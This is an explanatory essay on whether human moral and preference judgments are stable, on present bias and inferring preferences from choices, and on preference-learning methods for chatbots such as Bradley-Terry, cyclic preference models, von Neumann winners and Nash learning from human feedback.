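Moral philosophers seem no less susceptible to order effects, although many have known these cases for years. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave hundreds of professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of dilemmas in different orders, and the order effects were about the same size in all three groups. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm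 as a means to an end as worse than harm as a side effect. Some of them may therefore have adjusted their principles to fit judgments that depended on the order of the questions.

In a second paper, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to wait and consider other ways of describing the case before answering. This did not reduce order effects in trolley cases or framing effects in a version of the Asian disease problem. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less susceptible, nor were those who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

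### Whether framing makes moral judgments unreliable

In *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that because framing affects moral intuitions in this way, nobody is justified in relying on one without independent support. He was arguing against the view that some moral beliefs need no such support. Whether it is wrong to push the man doesn't depend on which dilemma someone read first, so if a person would call it wrong after one dilemma and permissible after another, one of those answers must be mistaken.

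Demaree-Cotton (2016) replied, in *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?*, that the argument depends on how often framing changes a judgment. A statistically significant effect might involve only a few people. She reanalysed the experiments and estimated that about 80 percent of judgments would stay the same under the other framing, so in her view most moral intuitions are fairly reliable despite framing effects.

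If 20 percent of people would change their answer to a yes-or-no question when its framing changes, each of them is right under one framing and wrong under the other. When both framings are equally common, framing therefore causes about 10 percent of people to answer wrongly. By the same reasoning, order would have to change nearly everyone's answers to make moral judgment no better than a coin flip.

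But 80 percent may be too high. Most of these experiments compare groups that saw different versions, so they measure only the net change. If 25 percent of people would switch from yes to no and 5 percent from no to yes, the groups would differ by 20 points, even though 30 percent of people would change their answers. A judgment that stays the same under reframing can also be wrong for other reasons.

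Sinnott-Armstrong could also reply that someone who relies on an intuition needs to know whether it is among the stable 80 percent. The mistake of the philosophers who wrongly thought their opinions were stable supports this reply. His argument is much weaker, though, if people can tell which of their judgments are likely to change. Later experiments, which he helped to run, provide some evidence that they can.

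### The same kidney patients in every session

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in varying order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

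In one hard case from the second study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. Participants split almost evenly between the two, and on average they went against their own usual answer 14 percent of the time.

The rate was 5 to 10 percent for the controversial pairs in the first study, 12 to 14 percent for the three in the second, and 1 percent or less for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. The paper's summary gives a somewhat higher range for the controversial pairs, 10 to 18 percent.

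These rates understate how often two answers conflict, because either answer could be the unusual one. For the controversial pairs in the second study, two answers from the same person would differ roughly 20 percent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 percent of people changed their answers to trolley-type dilemmas. Thomas and colleagues cite similar results for search judges, who gave a different label to a near-identical copy of a document 15 to 24 percent of the time.

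Carelessness probably isn't the main cause in the kidney experiments. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in the hard case above.

The instability came mainly from close calls. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, scoring each patient by a weighted sum of the patient's features. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be (a correlation of 0.43 between score gap and stability in the controversial cases). This supports Demaree-Cotton's side of the argument, since someone who finds a choice difficult has reason to suspect that her answer may change. But the experiment varied only the layout of the same facts, and judging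 one trolley case may affect the judgment of another more strongly.

### Moral change or noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session included the same six pairs of patients, each shown twice. On average, participants' answers differed from their usual one 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient was better than the other in several respects.

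The researchers also wanted to know whether people's reasons for choosing had changed. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, used the models to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how well each person's predictions agreed across sessions. Agreement tended to be lower between sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

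That trend is better evidence of change than the disagreement itself. Sixty answers is a small sample for estimating how much someone cares about eight features, so two models of a person would disagree somewhat even if the person's views never changed. Another measure is a running total of the squared changes in each feature's importance from session to session. It rose steeply in the least stable group, but it can't fall, and noise alone would make it rise.

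Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability and found three patterns:

- People who gave stable answers to the repeated pairs came to rely more on the feature they cared about most.
- People with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features, with little change over time.
- People who were unstable in both respects also weighed many features, but the weights shifted substantially between sessions.

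The least stable group was also the hardest to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. With a single model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. A gap is unsurprising, since no model can predict an arbitrary change of answer. But in three of four tests on the least stable group, models trained on one session also made more errors as time passed. Random slips wouldn't explain that increase, because they would make predictions worse from the start.

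These results don't distinguish a change in someone's moral views from noise. Someone who comes to rely on fewer features might have worked out what matters to her, or she might be tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues say that a developer should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that choices alone can't show which has happened. They call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

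Repeated choices can still help explain why an answer changed. Each repeated pair appeared twice in a session, so a researcher could use Birnbaum's true-and-error model to separate slips from real changes. An answer that changes once and stays changed suggests a new view, while one that keeps switching suggests mood or indecision.

Participants' stated reasons could then help distinguish a considered change from a lasting shortcut. But the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can confidently explain choices they never made, so a researcher should check any stated reason against later choices. For example, if a participant says she no longer counts past drinking against patients, a model of her choices in the next session should give drinking little weight.

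## Choices that change as the moment arrives: present bias

It is often hard to say why someone's answer changes from one week to the next, but one kind of change is more predictable. People plan to eat fruit or start work early, but when the moment arrives they eat chocolate or put the work off. Economists explain many of these broken plans by present bias, the extra weight that people give to immediate outcomes. Present bias makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour, because an observer sees what people did at the last moment and not what they had planned.

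### How a plan comes undone

In the standard model of choice over time, called exponential discounting, a person multiplies the value of an outcome by a factor δ, usually just below 1, for each period she has to wait. Outcomes now, one period away and two periods away therefore get weights of 1, δ and δ². Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson later made popular, adds a second factor, β, that applies equally to everything that isn't immediate:

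1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ...

If β is 1, the two models are the same. If β is below 1, the person is present-biased.

In the earlier example, a person chooses between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Suppose β is 0.9, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and she enjoys the money on the day it arrives. Today both sums are in the future, so she values them at 90 and 99 and plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 the $100 is immediate, so she values it at 100. She still values the $110 at 99, so she takes the $100. An exponential discounter never reverses like this, because she compares 100 with 110 × δ however far away the two dates are.

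A naive person expects to stick to her plan and is surprised each time she doesn't. A sophisticated person foresees that she will take the $100, so she might ask someone to lock in the $110 for her.

Plans also fail for reasons other than present bias. Someone who no longer likes fruit will choose chocolate for next week as well as for today, whereas a present-biased person who eats chocolate today still chooses fruit for next week. Uncertainty can look like present bias too, because a payment today is certain but a promised one may never come. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) cites an experiment in which people preferred a certain early payment to a later one with an 80 percent chance of arriving. They became more patient when the early payment had a 50 percent chance and the later one a 40 percent chance, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely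 to arrive as the early one. Temptation can also disrupt plans, but it depends on a state such as hunger, and a hungry person may choose badly for next week too.

### Snacks, tedious work and cash

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) separated hunger from present bias by offering free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose either fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The researchers also varied at which of these times the snack would arrive. When they returned with the snacks, they let people choose again.

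In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, people chose far more unhealthy snacks to eat immediately than they had chosen a week ahead. Hungry people also chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just eaten. β can't explain this second difference, since the snack was a week away for everyone. The researchers had predicted the shift towards unhealthy snacks even for people who were equally hungry both times, and they report that their main predictions were strongly confirmed. Because people didn't know they would choose again, the experiment can't show whether they would have foreseen their own change.

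Augenblick and colleagues studied work instead of food. Over seven weeks, 102 people at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in the game Tetris. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks at various exchange rates. In the second week, with the first batch now due, they divided the same tasks again. The computer selected one of these decisions to take effect. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so the choices affected the timing of the work but not the pay.

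People assigned about 9 percent more tasks to the earlier date when they decided a week ahead than when they decided on that date. When the same people divided cash between dates, they showed almost no present bias. One would expect this if people don't spend money on the day they receive it. Someone who can borrow or save has no reason to take a worse payment just to enjoy herself today.

The researchers also offered a commitment device, which made a person's early plan more likely to take effect than her later revision. When it was free, 59 percent wanted it, mainly people whose allocations had shown present bias. That suggests these people were at least partly sophisticated. But demand disappeared once the device cost anything.

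Present bias may not be the only cause of such reversals. In an experiment by Gibson and co-authors, present bias alone could not explain how people responded to information about their own past choices, but their responses were consistent with optimism. An optimist who overestimates how much free time she will have next week would break her plans even if she gave no extra weight to the present, and she would see little need for commitment.

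The 9 percent shift could also be an underestimate, because each choice in the Berkeley experiment had only a chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect.

### How strong present bias is

Researchers who set out to find present bias may be more likely to publish results that show it. Estimates from imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true value of β. If most fall below it, higher estimates have probably gone unreported. Statisticians correct for this by filling in the studies that seem to be missing, or by estimating what a perfectly precise study would find.

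*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided money or work between dates. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) also included other methods, such as lists of choices between a sooner and a later payment.

| Meta-analysis | Reward | β before correction | β after correction |
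|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Food, effort, health and others | 0.66 | No sign of selective reporting |

The ranges come from different methods of correction. The two meta-analyses disagree about money mostly because they cover different experiments. When Cheung and colleagues looked only at the kind of experiment Imai and colleagues had used, they got 0.98.

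The same researchers expanded their collection to 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025). Their corrected estimate for money rose to 0.94, but for other rewards they found a β of 0.75, again with no sign of selective reporting. If δ is close to 1, someone with a β of 0.94 would keep to a plan to wait if the later sum was at least about 7 percent larger, so she would wait for the $110. With a β of 0.75, she would give up a later reward even if it was as much as a third larger. Present bias is therefore weak for money but probably strong enough to matter for food and other things that people consume immediately. The estimates don't show that the quasi-hyperbolic formula is right, since other forms of discounting also produce reversals.

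A learner can't safely use someone's β for one kind of reward to correct their choices about another. Among 697 low-income Chinese high-school students, Cheung and colleagues found strong present bias for both money and food, and the two had a correlation of 0.60. The students' measured time preferences also predicted how much they drank and how well they did at school. But Augenblick and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between present bias for money and present bias for work.

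### What a learner gets wrong

Read and van Leeuwen give a numerical example. Suppose a healthy snack is worth 25 to someone while she eats it and 200 later, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 both then and later. With a β of 0.5 and no other discounting, a week ahead she values the healthy snack at 112.5 and the unhealthy one at 100. When she is about to eat, the values are 125 and 150, so she takes the unhealthy one. A model trained only on this choice, under the assumption that people are consistent, will score the unhealthy snack higher, even though without discounting the healthy snack is worth 225 and the unhealthy one 200.

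More data would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, because the person chooses the unhealthy snack every day. Treating her choices as noisy doesn't help either, since noise would explain only occasional lapses.

Paid annotators have little opportunity to make this error, because they don't live with the consequences of either answer. It is a greater risk for systems that learn from what people click, watch or buy.

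### Inferring preferences and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an algorithm that compares many possible models of a person. Each model specifies her values, her beliefs, how randomly she acts, how steeply she discounts the future, and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. The algorithm calculates how probable the person's actual choices would be under each model, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which models are most plausible.

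This model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. A naive person plans as if her future self will keep the weights she gives outcomes today, while a sophisticated person predicts what her future self will actually choose.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a donut shop, and she goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer her starting point, and if she had preferred the café throughout, she would have walked on. So either she acts very randomly or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she reaches the shop. Beth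 has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she walks to the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

One person chose donuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. From these three choices, the model inferred a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and could account for the café visit only as noise.

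The researchers then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 percent thought she preferred the café. This shows that people don't simply count choices, but 54 percent is too close to half to show that they reliably side with the café. In another experiment, 120 people knew that she was well informed and had gone to the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. People without that background more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer donut shop or that she preferred the second one. The model also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency.

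Agreement with human observers shows that the method matches common sense, but not that the inferred preferences are true. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards. They also tested the method on a grid with a few restaurants, where a computer can check every combination of values and biases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They prove that if the agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its preferences to identify the best course of action for it. More computing power won't remove this limit, so a learner needs other evidence, such as what people choose in advance or whether they ask for ways to commit themselves.

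### Why more usage can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a similar idea to online platforms. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

In one model, two systems control a user's behaviour as she scrolls through a feed. System 1 is impulsive, and whenever an item appeals to it, she continues to the next one. Otherwise system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she visits the platform at all.

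After each item, there is a probability q that she is still interested in what the feed offers. While she is interested, each item is worth v on average, and she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Once her interest has ended, further items are worth nothing to her, but system 1 keeps her there with probability p each time. If she visits, the averages per session are:

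items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the time when she is interested and the second covers the time when she would rather leave. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 4/5, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 8/9, p = 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop (q = 4/5, p = 4/5) | 9 | 1 |

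Both changes increase usage by the same amount, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to leave, sessions will grow until they average 10 items, when the user gains nothing by visiting. Beyond that she stops visiting, so the platform's figures would show usage climbing steadily and then dropping to zero.

Usage is sometimes a reasonable guide to value. If the items that are hardest to stop viewing are also more enjoyable, value and usage may rise together at first and only later diverge. The decision to visit is better evidence of value than the length of the visit, because it comes from deliberate, system 2 thinking. But it shows only that the user expects to gain something.

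This theory explains how usage and value could diverge but doesn't measure how often they do. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results fit the model, but they would also be expected if a platform put advertising ahead of its users.

### Which self should count

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. The strongest reason for siding with the planner is that the person shares the planner's preferences nearly all the time. In the example with $100 and $110, on each of the 30 days before the first payment, the person prefers to wait for the $110, and changes their mind only on the day itself. Many people also commit themselves to the planner's choice when they can, as the Berkeley participants did when commitment was free.

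The best argument for the chooser is that she knows what the experience is like. Someone who has just had lunch may be a poor judge of what she will want when hungry. Read and van Leeuwen argue that the preferences that should count are those a person will have when the consequences occur. By this standard the planner can be wrong, as when hungry employees ordered unhealthy snacks for a time when they would be full. But some consequences of eating a chocolate bar come long after the pleasure, when the chooser's hunger has gone. The argument also has little force in the Berkeley experiment, where the planners knew how tedious the work was because everyone had to complete ten tasks of each kind before every decision.

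One could also deny that either the planning self or the acting self has authority. The same choices fit a patient person who gives in to temptation and a person who lives for the moment but makes overambitious plans. β measures how far the plan and the action differ, but the choices don't show which is the mistake, so calling the difference a "bias" assumes that the action is.

This last argument holds if a learner sees only choices, but it can often get other evidence. A person's plan deserves more weight than her later choice if she knew what she was planning for and asks to be held to it, but less if she made the plan in a different state, such as when hungry. To gather such evidence, a platform could let users set a daily limit in advance that they can change only for the following day. If people keep renewing a limit that cuts their sessions short, they probably don't want longer sessions.

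## Learning from choices without assuming a ranking

A platform that lets users set their own limits has evidence of what they want besides their choices, but a chatbot developer usually has only a set of comparisons between answers, some of which contradict one another. The simplest method gives each answer a single score and treats the contradictions as mistakes. Other methods rely less on a ranking, and the most radical of them train a model to vary its answers at random.

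### Keeping the single score

Annotators might compare three answers, judging each pair equally often, and choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 70 percent of the time each. The Bradley-Terry model would then give all three answers the same score, because each wins half its comparisons.

The result is worse if some pairs come up more often than others. Suppose annotators judge A against B 300 times and the other pairs 100 times each, and the preferences stay at 70 percent. A now wins most of its comparisons, because most of them are against the answer it beats. The fit puts A above C by 0.23 and C above B by the same amount. Reinforcement learning would then favour A, although annotators choose C over A 70 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues cite this dependence on the mix of comparisons as a reason to predict the winner of each pair directly. With enough data, a model that does this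 should learn the same 70 percent however often a pair appears.

A developer who suspects careless labelling can add a flip rate, e, to the formula:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e) × P(A over B) + e × P(B over A)

If the flip rate e is 10 percent and 70 percent of labels favour A, annotators really prefer A 75 percent of the time. Including the flip rate mainly helps by limiting the damage from a single bad label. When A's score is 5 points above B's, the ordinary model gives a label favouring B a probability of 0.7 percent, so one such label pulls the two scores strongly together. With the flip rate, that probability never falls below 10 percent, so the label has little effect.

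This accounts for mistakes on easy pairs, but it doesn't help with the cycle. Each side of the cycle would now need a score gap of 1.1 instead of 0.85, but the gaps must still add up to zero, so the best fit is still three equal scores.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A developer can measure the cycle instead of discarding it. Suppose annotators choose A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 70 percent, and C over A 60 percent. We first convert each percentage to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. This is the score gap the Bradley-Terry model would need to fit that pair alone.

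| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

Score gaps add up to zero around a cycle, so any total other than zero must come from the cyclic part. Here the total is about 2.64, or 0.88 for each of the three sides. Subtracting that from each side leaves ordinary score gaps, with A first and C barely ahead of B. Mathematicians call this split a Hodge decomposition.

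The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so we can calculate how much a single score would miss. In this example, the cyclic part accounts for 83 percent of the total. If annotators had chosen A over C about 90 percent of the time, that share would have been close to zero.

Random variation can also produce a cyclic part when the underlying preferences have no cycle. With three evenly matched answers and 20 labels per pair, the cyclic part would exceed 0.26 in either direction about a third of the time. If annotators judge only one pair of answers per prompt, the comparisons form no loop, so the cyclic part is zero whatever the annotators prefer.

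### Giving each answer more than one number

A model that predicts winners directly can represent cycles as well as measure them. The simplest kind takes both answers as input and estimates which one people would prefer. However, its prediction can depend on which answer comes first, and comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a different team from the one that studied disputed pairs, propose a general preference model that reads each answer once and describes it with a short list of numbers. With two numbers per answer, the preference for A over B is

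s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The logistic formula then converts s into a probability. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of the answers can't affect the result.

If the second number is 1 for every answer, s(A,B) is a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The answers then lie along a straight line when we plot the two numbers. To represent a cycle, we can place them on a circle of radius 1 instead. For answers at angles α and β, the formula becomes

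s(A,B) = sin(β − α)

Each answer now beats every answer less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with s = 0.87, or a probability of 70 percent. These results reproduce the cycle that the Bradley-Terry model turned into a three-way tie.

Longer lists add more planes, each with its own pair of numbers. The model weights each plane's result according to the prompt, then adds up the weighted results. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes it can represent any table of pairwise preferences.

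They tested it on artificial cycles made by switching criteria between pairs. It predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model got between 50 and 63 percent right. A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so a model that gives each option a single score can get at most 67 percent right.

On RewardBench, the test with known winners, the new model improved accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a small language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with a larger one. A single score could in principle get all of these pairs right, so the gain can't come from representing cycles in the test. The model may have learned better from contradictory training labels, or benefited from having more numbers per answer or weights that depend on the prompt.

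Most of that gain disappeared in a later comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same two language models and a harder test, RewardBench 2. The general preference model beat Bradley-Terry by only 0.5 points with the smaller language model, and with the larger one the two methods were level.

### Combining a score with a cycle

Huang and colleagues also found a geometric weakness in the general preference model. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth answer, D, beats all three. On the circle, D beats only answers within the half-turn after it, but three answers that form a cycle never fit inside a half-turn. Two numbers per answer therefore cannot represent these preferences. Longer lists of numbers can represent some such combinations, but for any fixed length there is a cycle for which no D can beat every answer.

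Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic formula:

s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

If the cyclic part never exceeds 1 and D scores 2 points above the others, D beats them all, while A, B and C can still form a cycle.

On RewardBench 2, the hybrid beat the better of the two older models by 1.2 points with the smaller language model and 0.9 with the larger one. Minor design choices mattered about as much. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components, accuracy fell by up to 1.1 points in some versions and rose by up to 0.6 in others. They also cite the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers as evidence that it handles complex preferences. With the larger model, the hybrid scored 74.51 percent on those questions against 73.53, the difference that one more correct answer out of 102 would make.

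The hybrid also doesn't separate the two parts as cleanly as the Hodge decomposition does. Its cyclic part contains no ranking only if the answers' positions average out to the centre of the circle. In a trained model they did not, so the cyclic part probably contained some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic the labels are.

### The von Neumann winner

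Even an accurate model of pairwise preferences does not determine which answer a chatbot should give. In the example with rates of 80, 70 and 60 percent, every answer loses to another. The usual proposal is the von Neumann winner, also known as the minimax winner. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) cites work on it going back to 1965.

Suppose two players each submit an answer, and the player whose answer an annotator prefers wins. Each player can choose an answer at random, with any probabilities. The von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities that wins at least half the time, whatever the other player does. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing, so it is a Nash equilibrium. A von Neumann winner always exists because the game treats both players alike.

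In rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to play each option a third of the time. Against rock, for example, this wins, ties and loses equally often, which scores 50 percent if a tie counts as half a win. If someone played rock 40 percent of the time and the others 30 percent each, an opponent who always played paper would beat them on average, scoring 0.4 + 0.15 = 55 percent.

For an uneven cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to how decisively one of the other two beats the other. In our example, the winners' margins above 50 percent are:

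- A over B: 30 points
- B over C: 20 points
- C over A: 10 points

A therefore gets a share of 20, B gets 10 and C gets 30, so the mixture is one-third A, one-sixth B and one-half C. This mixture wins against A 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5 of the time, and it also wins half the time against B and against C.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same labels would score A highest, since A wins 60 percent of its comparisons while B and C each win 45 percent. A model trained only to maximize that score would always give A, which loses to C 60 percent of the time.

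Munos and colleagues argue that mixtures are also less sensitive to small changes in the population. In their example, one group always prefers answer B to A, another always prefers A to C, and a third always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 32, 34 and 34 percent of people, A has the highest average win rate, and a model trained on a single score would always give A. If the proportions become 35, 32.5 and 32.5 percent, the same training would make the model always give B. The von Neumann winner barely changes. Its shares of A, B and C go from 34, 34 and 32 percent to 32.5, 32.5 and 35 percent.

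### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can produce far too many answers to calculate these shares directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues instead train the model to approach the equilibrium.

1. They train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. It can start as a language model asked to compare answers, which they then adjust to match human labels.
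2. The model in training writes one answer. An opponent writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the first answer's chance of winning. This estimate, minus one half, is the reward, so an even match earns nothing.
4. They subtract a penalty if the model in training has become much more likely than the original model to give that answer.
5. They update the model to make rewarded answers more likely, and repeat from the second step.

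The opponent in their main algorithm, Nash-MD, is a blend of the current model and the original. For each answer, the algorithm multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the current model gives the first one 90 percent of the time while the original gives it 50 percent of the time. An equal blend gives it 75 percent of the time.

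This blend addresses a problem with training a model against itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Its average play approaches the equilibrium, but the latest version may keep cycling through the three moves. Using the average would mean storing and running many old copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest version of Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. Their proof assumes a separate adjustable probability for every answer, which a neural network doesn't have.

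Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text, with another language model as the judge. The best version beat a standard RLHF model 60 percent of the time. The version trained purely by self-play beat it 49 percent of the time, and the version trained only against the original model beat it 15 percent of the time. They say the experiment was not meant to show that their method is better, partly because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model.

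### What later methods fixed

Later methods pursue the same equilibrium but make it cheaper or more reliable to reach.

| Method | Main change | Does the latest model approach the equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | The opponent is a blend of the current and original models | Yes, with the penalty |
| Self-play (SPO and SPPO) | The model competes only against its own answers | No, only the average does |
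| Direct Nash optimisation | Training in large batches on pairs with a clear winner | No, only the average does |
| Extragradient optimisation | Each update anticipates the next | Yes, with or without the penalty |

Direct Nash optimisation replaces reinforcement learning with the simpler task of learning to tell winning answers from losing ones. The training data can also include answers from a stronger model. Rosset and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way, using GPT-4 to judge answers and supply examples. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7 to 33 percent.

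Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, address the circling problem with an algorithm that takes a trial step, checks which answers would do well against the resulting model, and then goes back and uses that information to take the real step. If a model mostly plays rock, the trial step moves it towards paper. Scissors would then do better, so the real step moves it less far towards paper. With the penalty in place, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant proportion at each step. Noise in the estimated win rates doesn't slow this down, but it limits how close the model can get. An earlier method, MPO, converges at a similar rate, but Zhou and colleagues found no analysis of how noise affects it.

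### Do the gains come from modelling cycles?

These methods often score better than standard ones, but no experiment described here shows that handling cycles is the reason. Direct Nash optimisation is a poor test of this because it learns from a stronger model and discards close pairs, where contradictory labels are most likely.

Zhang and colleagues compared preference models more directly. They trained chatbots using either a Bradley-Terry model or their general preference model, and an AI judge compared the answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. After three rounds of training, the chatbots trained with the general preference model had higher win rates in all four comparisons. But their answers were also longer each time, and their win rates were lower once the benchmark adjusted for the judge's bias toward longer answers. In one comparison, their answers were 65 percent longer. Their raw win rate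 was 41.5 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for Bradley-Terry, but their adjusted rate was 39.0 percent, compared with 40.4 percent.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain, with shorter answers. Their chatbot reached an adjusted win rate of 56.5 percent, against 41.9 percent for one trained on a Bradley-Terry score with a similar algorithm. Their method keeps the planes of the general preference model separate, puts them on the same scale, and reduces the weight of any plane that starts to dominate.

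When Umer and colleagues used only one plane, the win rate was 44.2 percent. As the circle shows, one plane can represent a cycle, yet it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained. The other planes could represent more complicated cycles, but they also let the model track several qualities at once, which is how Umer and colleagues explain the improvement. Putting the planes on a common scale added about 4 points, and adjusting for dominant planes added nearly 4.

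Huang and colleagues got their best results from a training schedule that gives the cyclic part less weight than the ranking. With their setting, the schedule ignores the cyclic part in the first round, then gives it 29 percent of its full weight in the second and 42 percent in the third. This raised the adjusted win rate to 44.75 percent, from 43.0 percent when both parts had full weight throughout. It's hard to credit the improvement to cycles; the schedule may just help the model learn in a better order.

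A fairer test would compare two models that use equally long lists of numbers, only one of which has to combine them into a ranking. The labels would come from people who judged all three pairs in each trio. Until someone runs this test, the case for these methods rests more on what they could represent than on demonstrated gains.

### When the solution is a mixture

The von Neumann winner can be a single answer. Liu and colleagues prove that, with no penalty and no tied pairs, this happens exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others, and it is then the only solution. No other single answer can be the winner, because a model that always gave it would lose to any answer that most people preferred to it. Without such a majority favourite, the solution must randomise among at least three answers.

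A cycle alone therefore doesn't require a mixture. In one of their examples, three answers beat one another in a circle 51, 51 and 54 percent of the time, but a fourth beats them 53, 52 and 51 percent of the time. The solution is to always give the fourth answer.

A Bradley-Terry model can rank a majority favourite below another option. Suppose D beats both A and B in 51 percent of comparisons, while A beats B in 90 percent. If annotators judge each pair equally often, A gets the highest score because of its large win over B. The von Neumann winner is D whether or not B is available. Whether D is the better choice depends on what the percentages mean, since A's large lead over B might be evidence of quality that is not reflected in D's narrow majorities.

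Liu and colleagues also show that when a fixed number of judges rank answers under the Luce model with bounded weights, a majority favourite becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three judges, the chance of a favourite is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers roughly halves it. They conclude that Nash learning will usually preserve a variety of answers.

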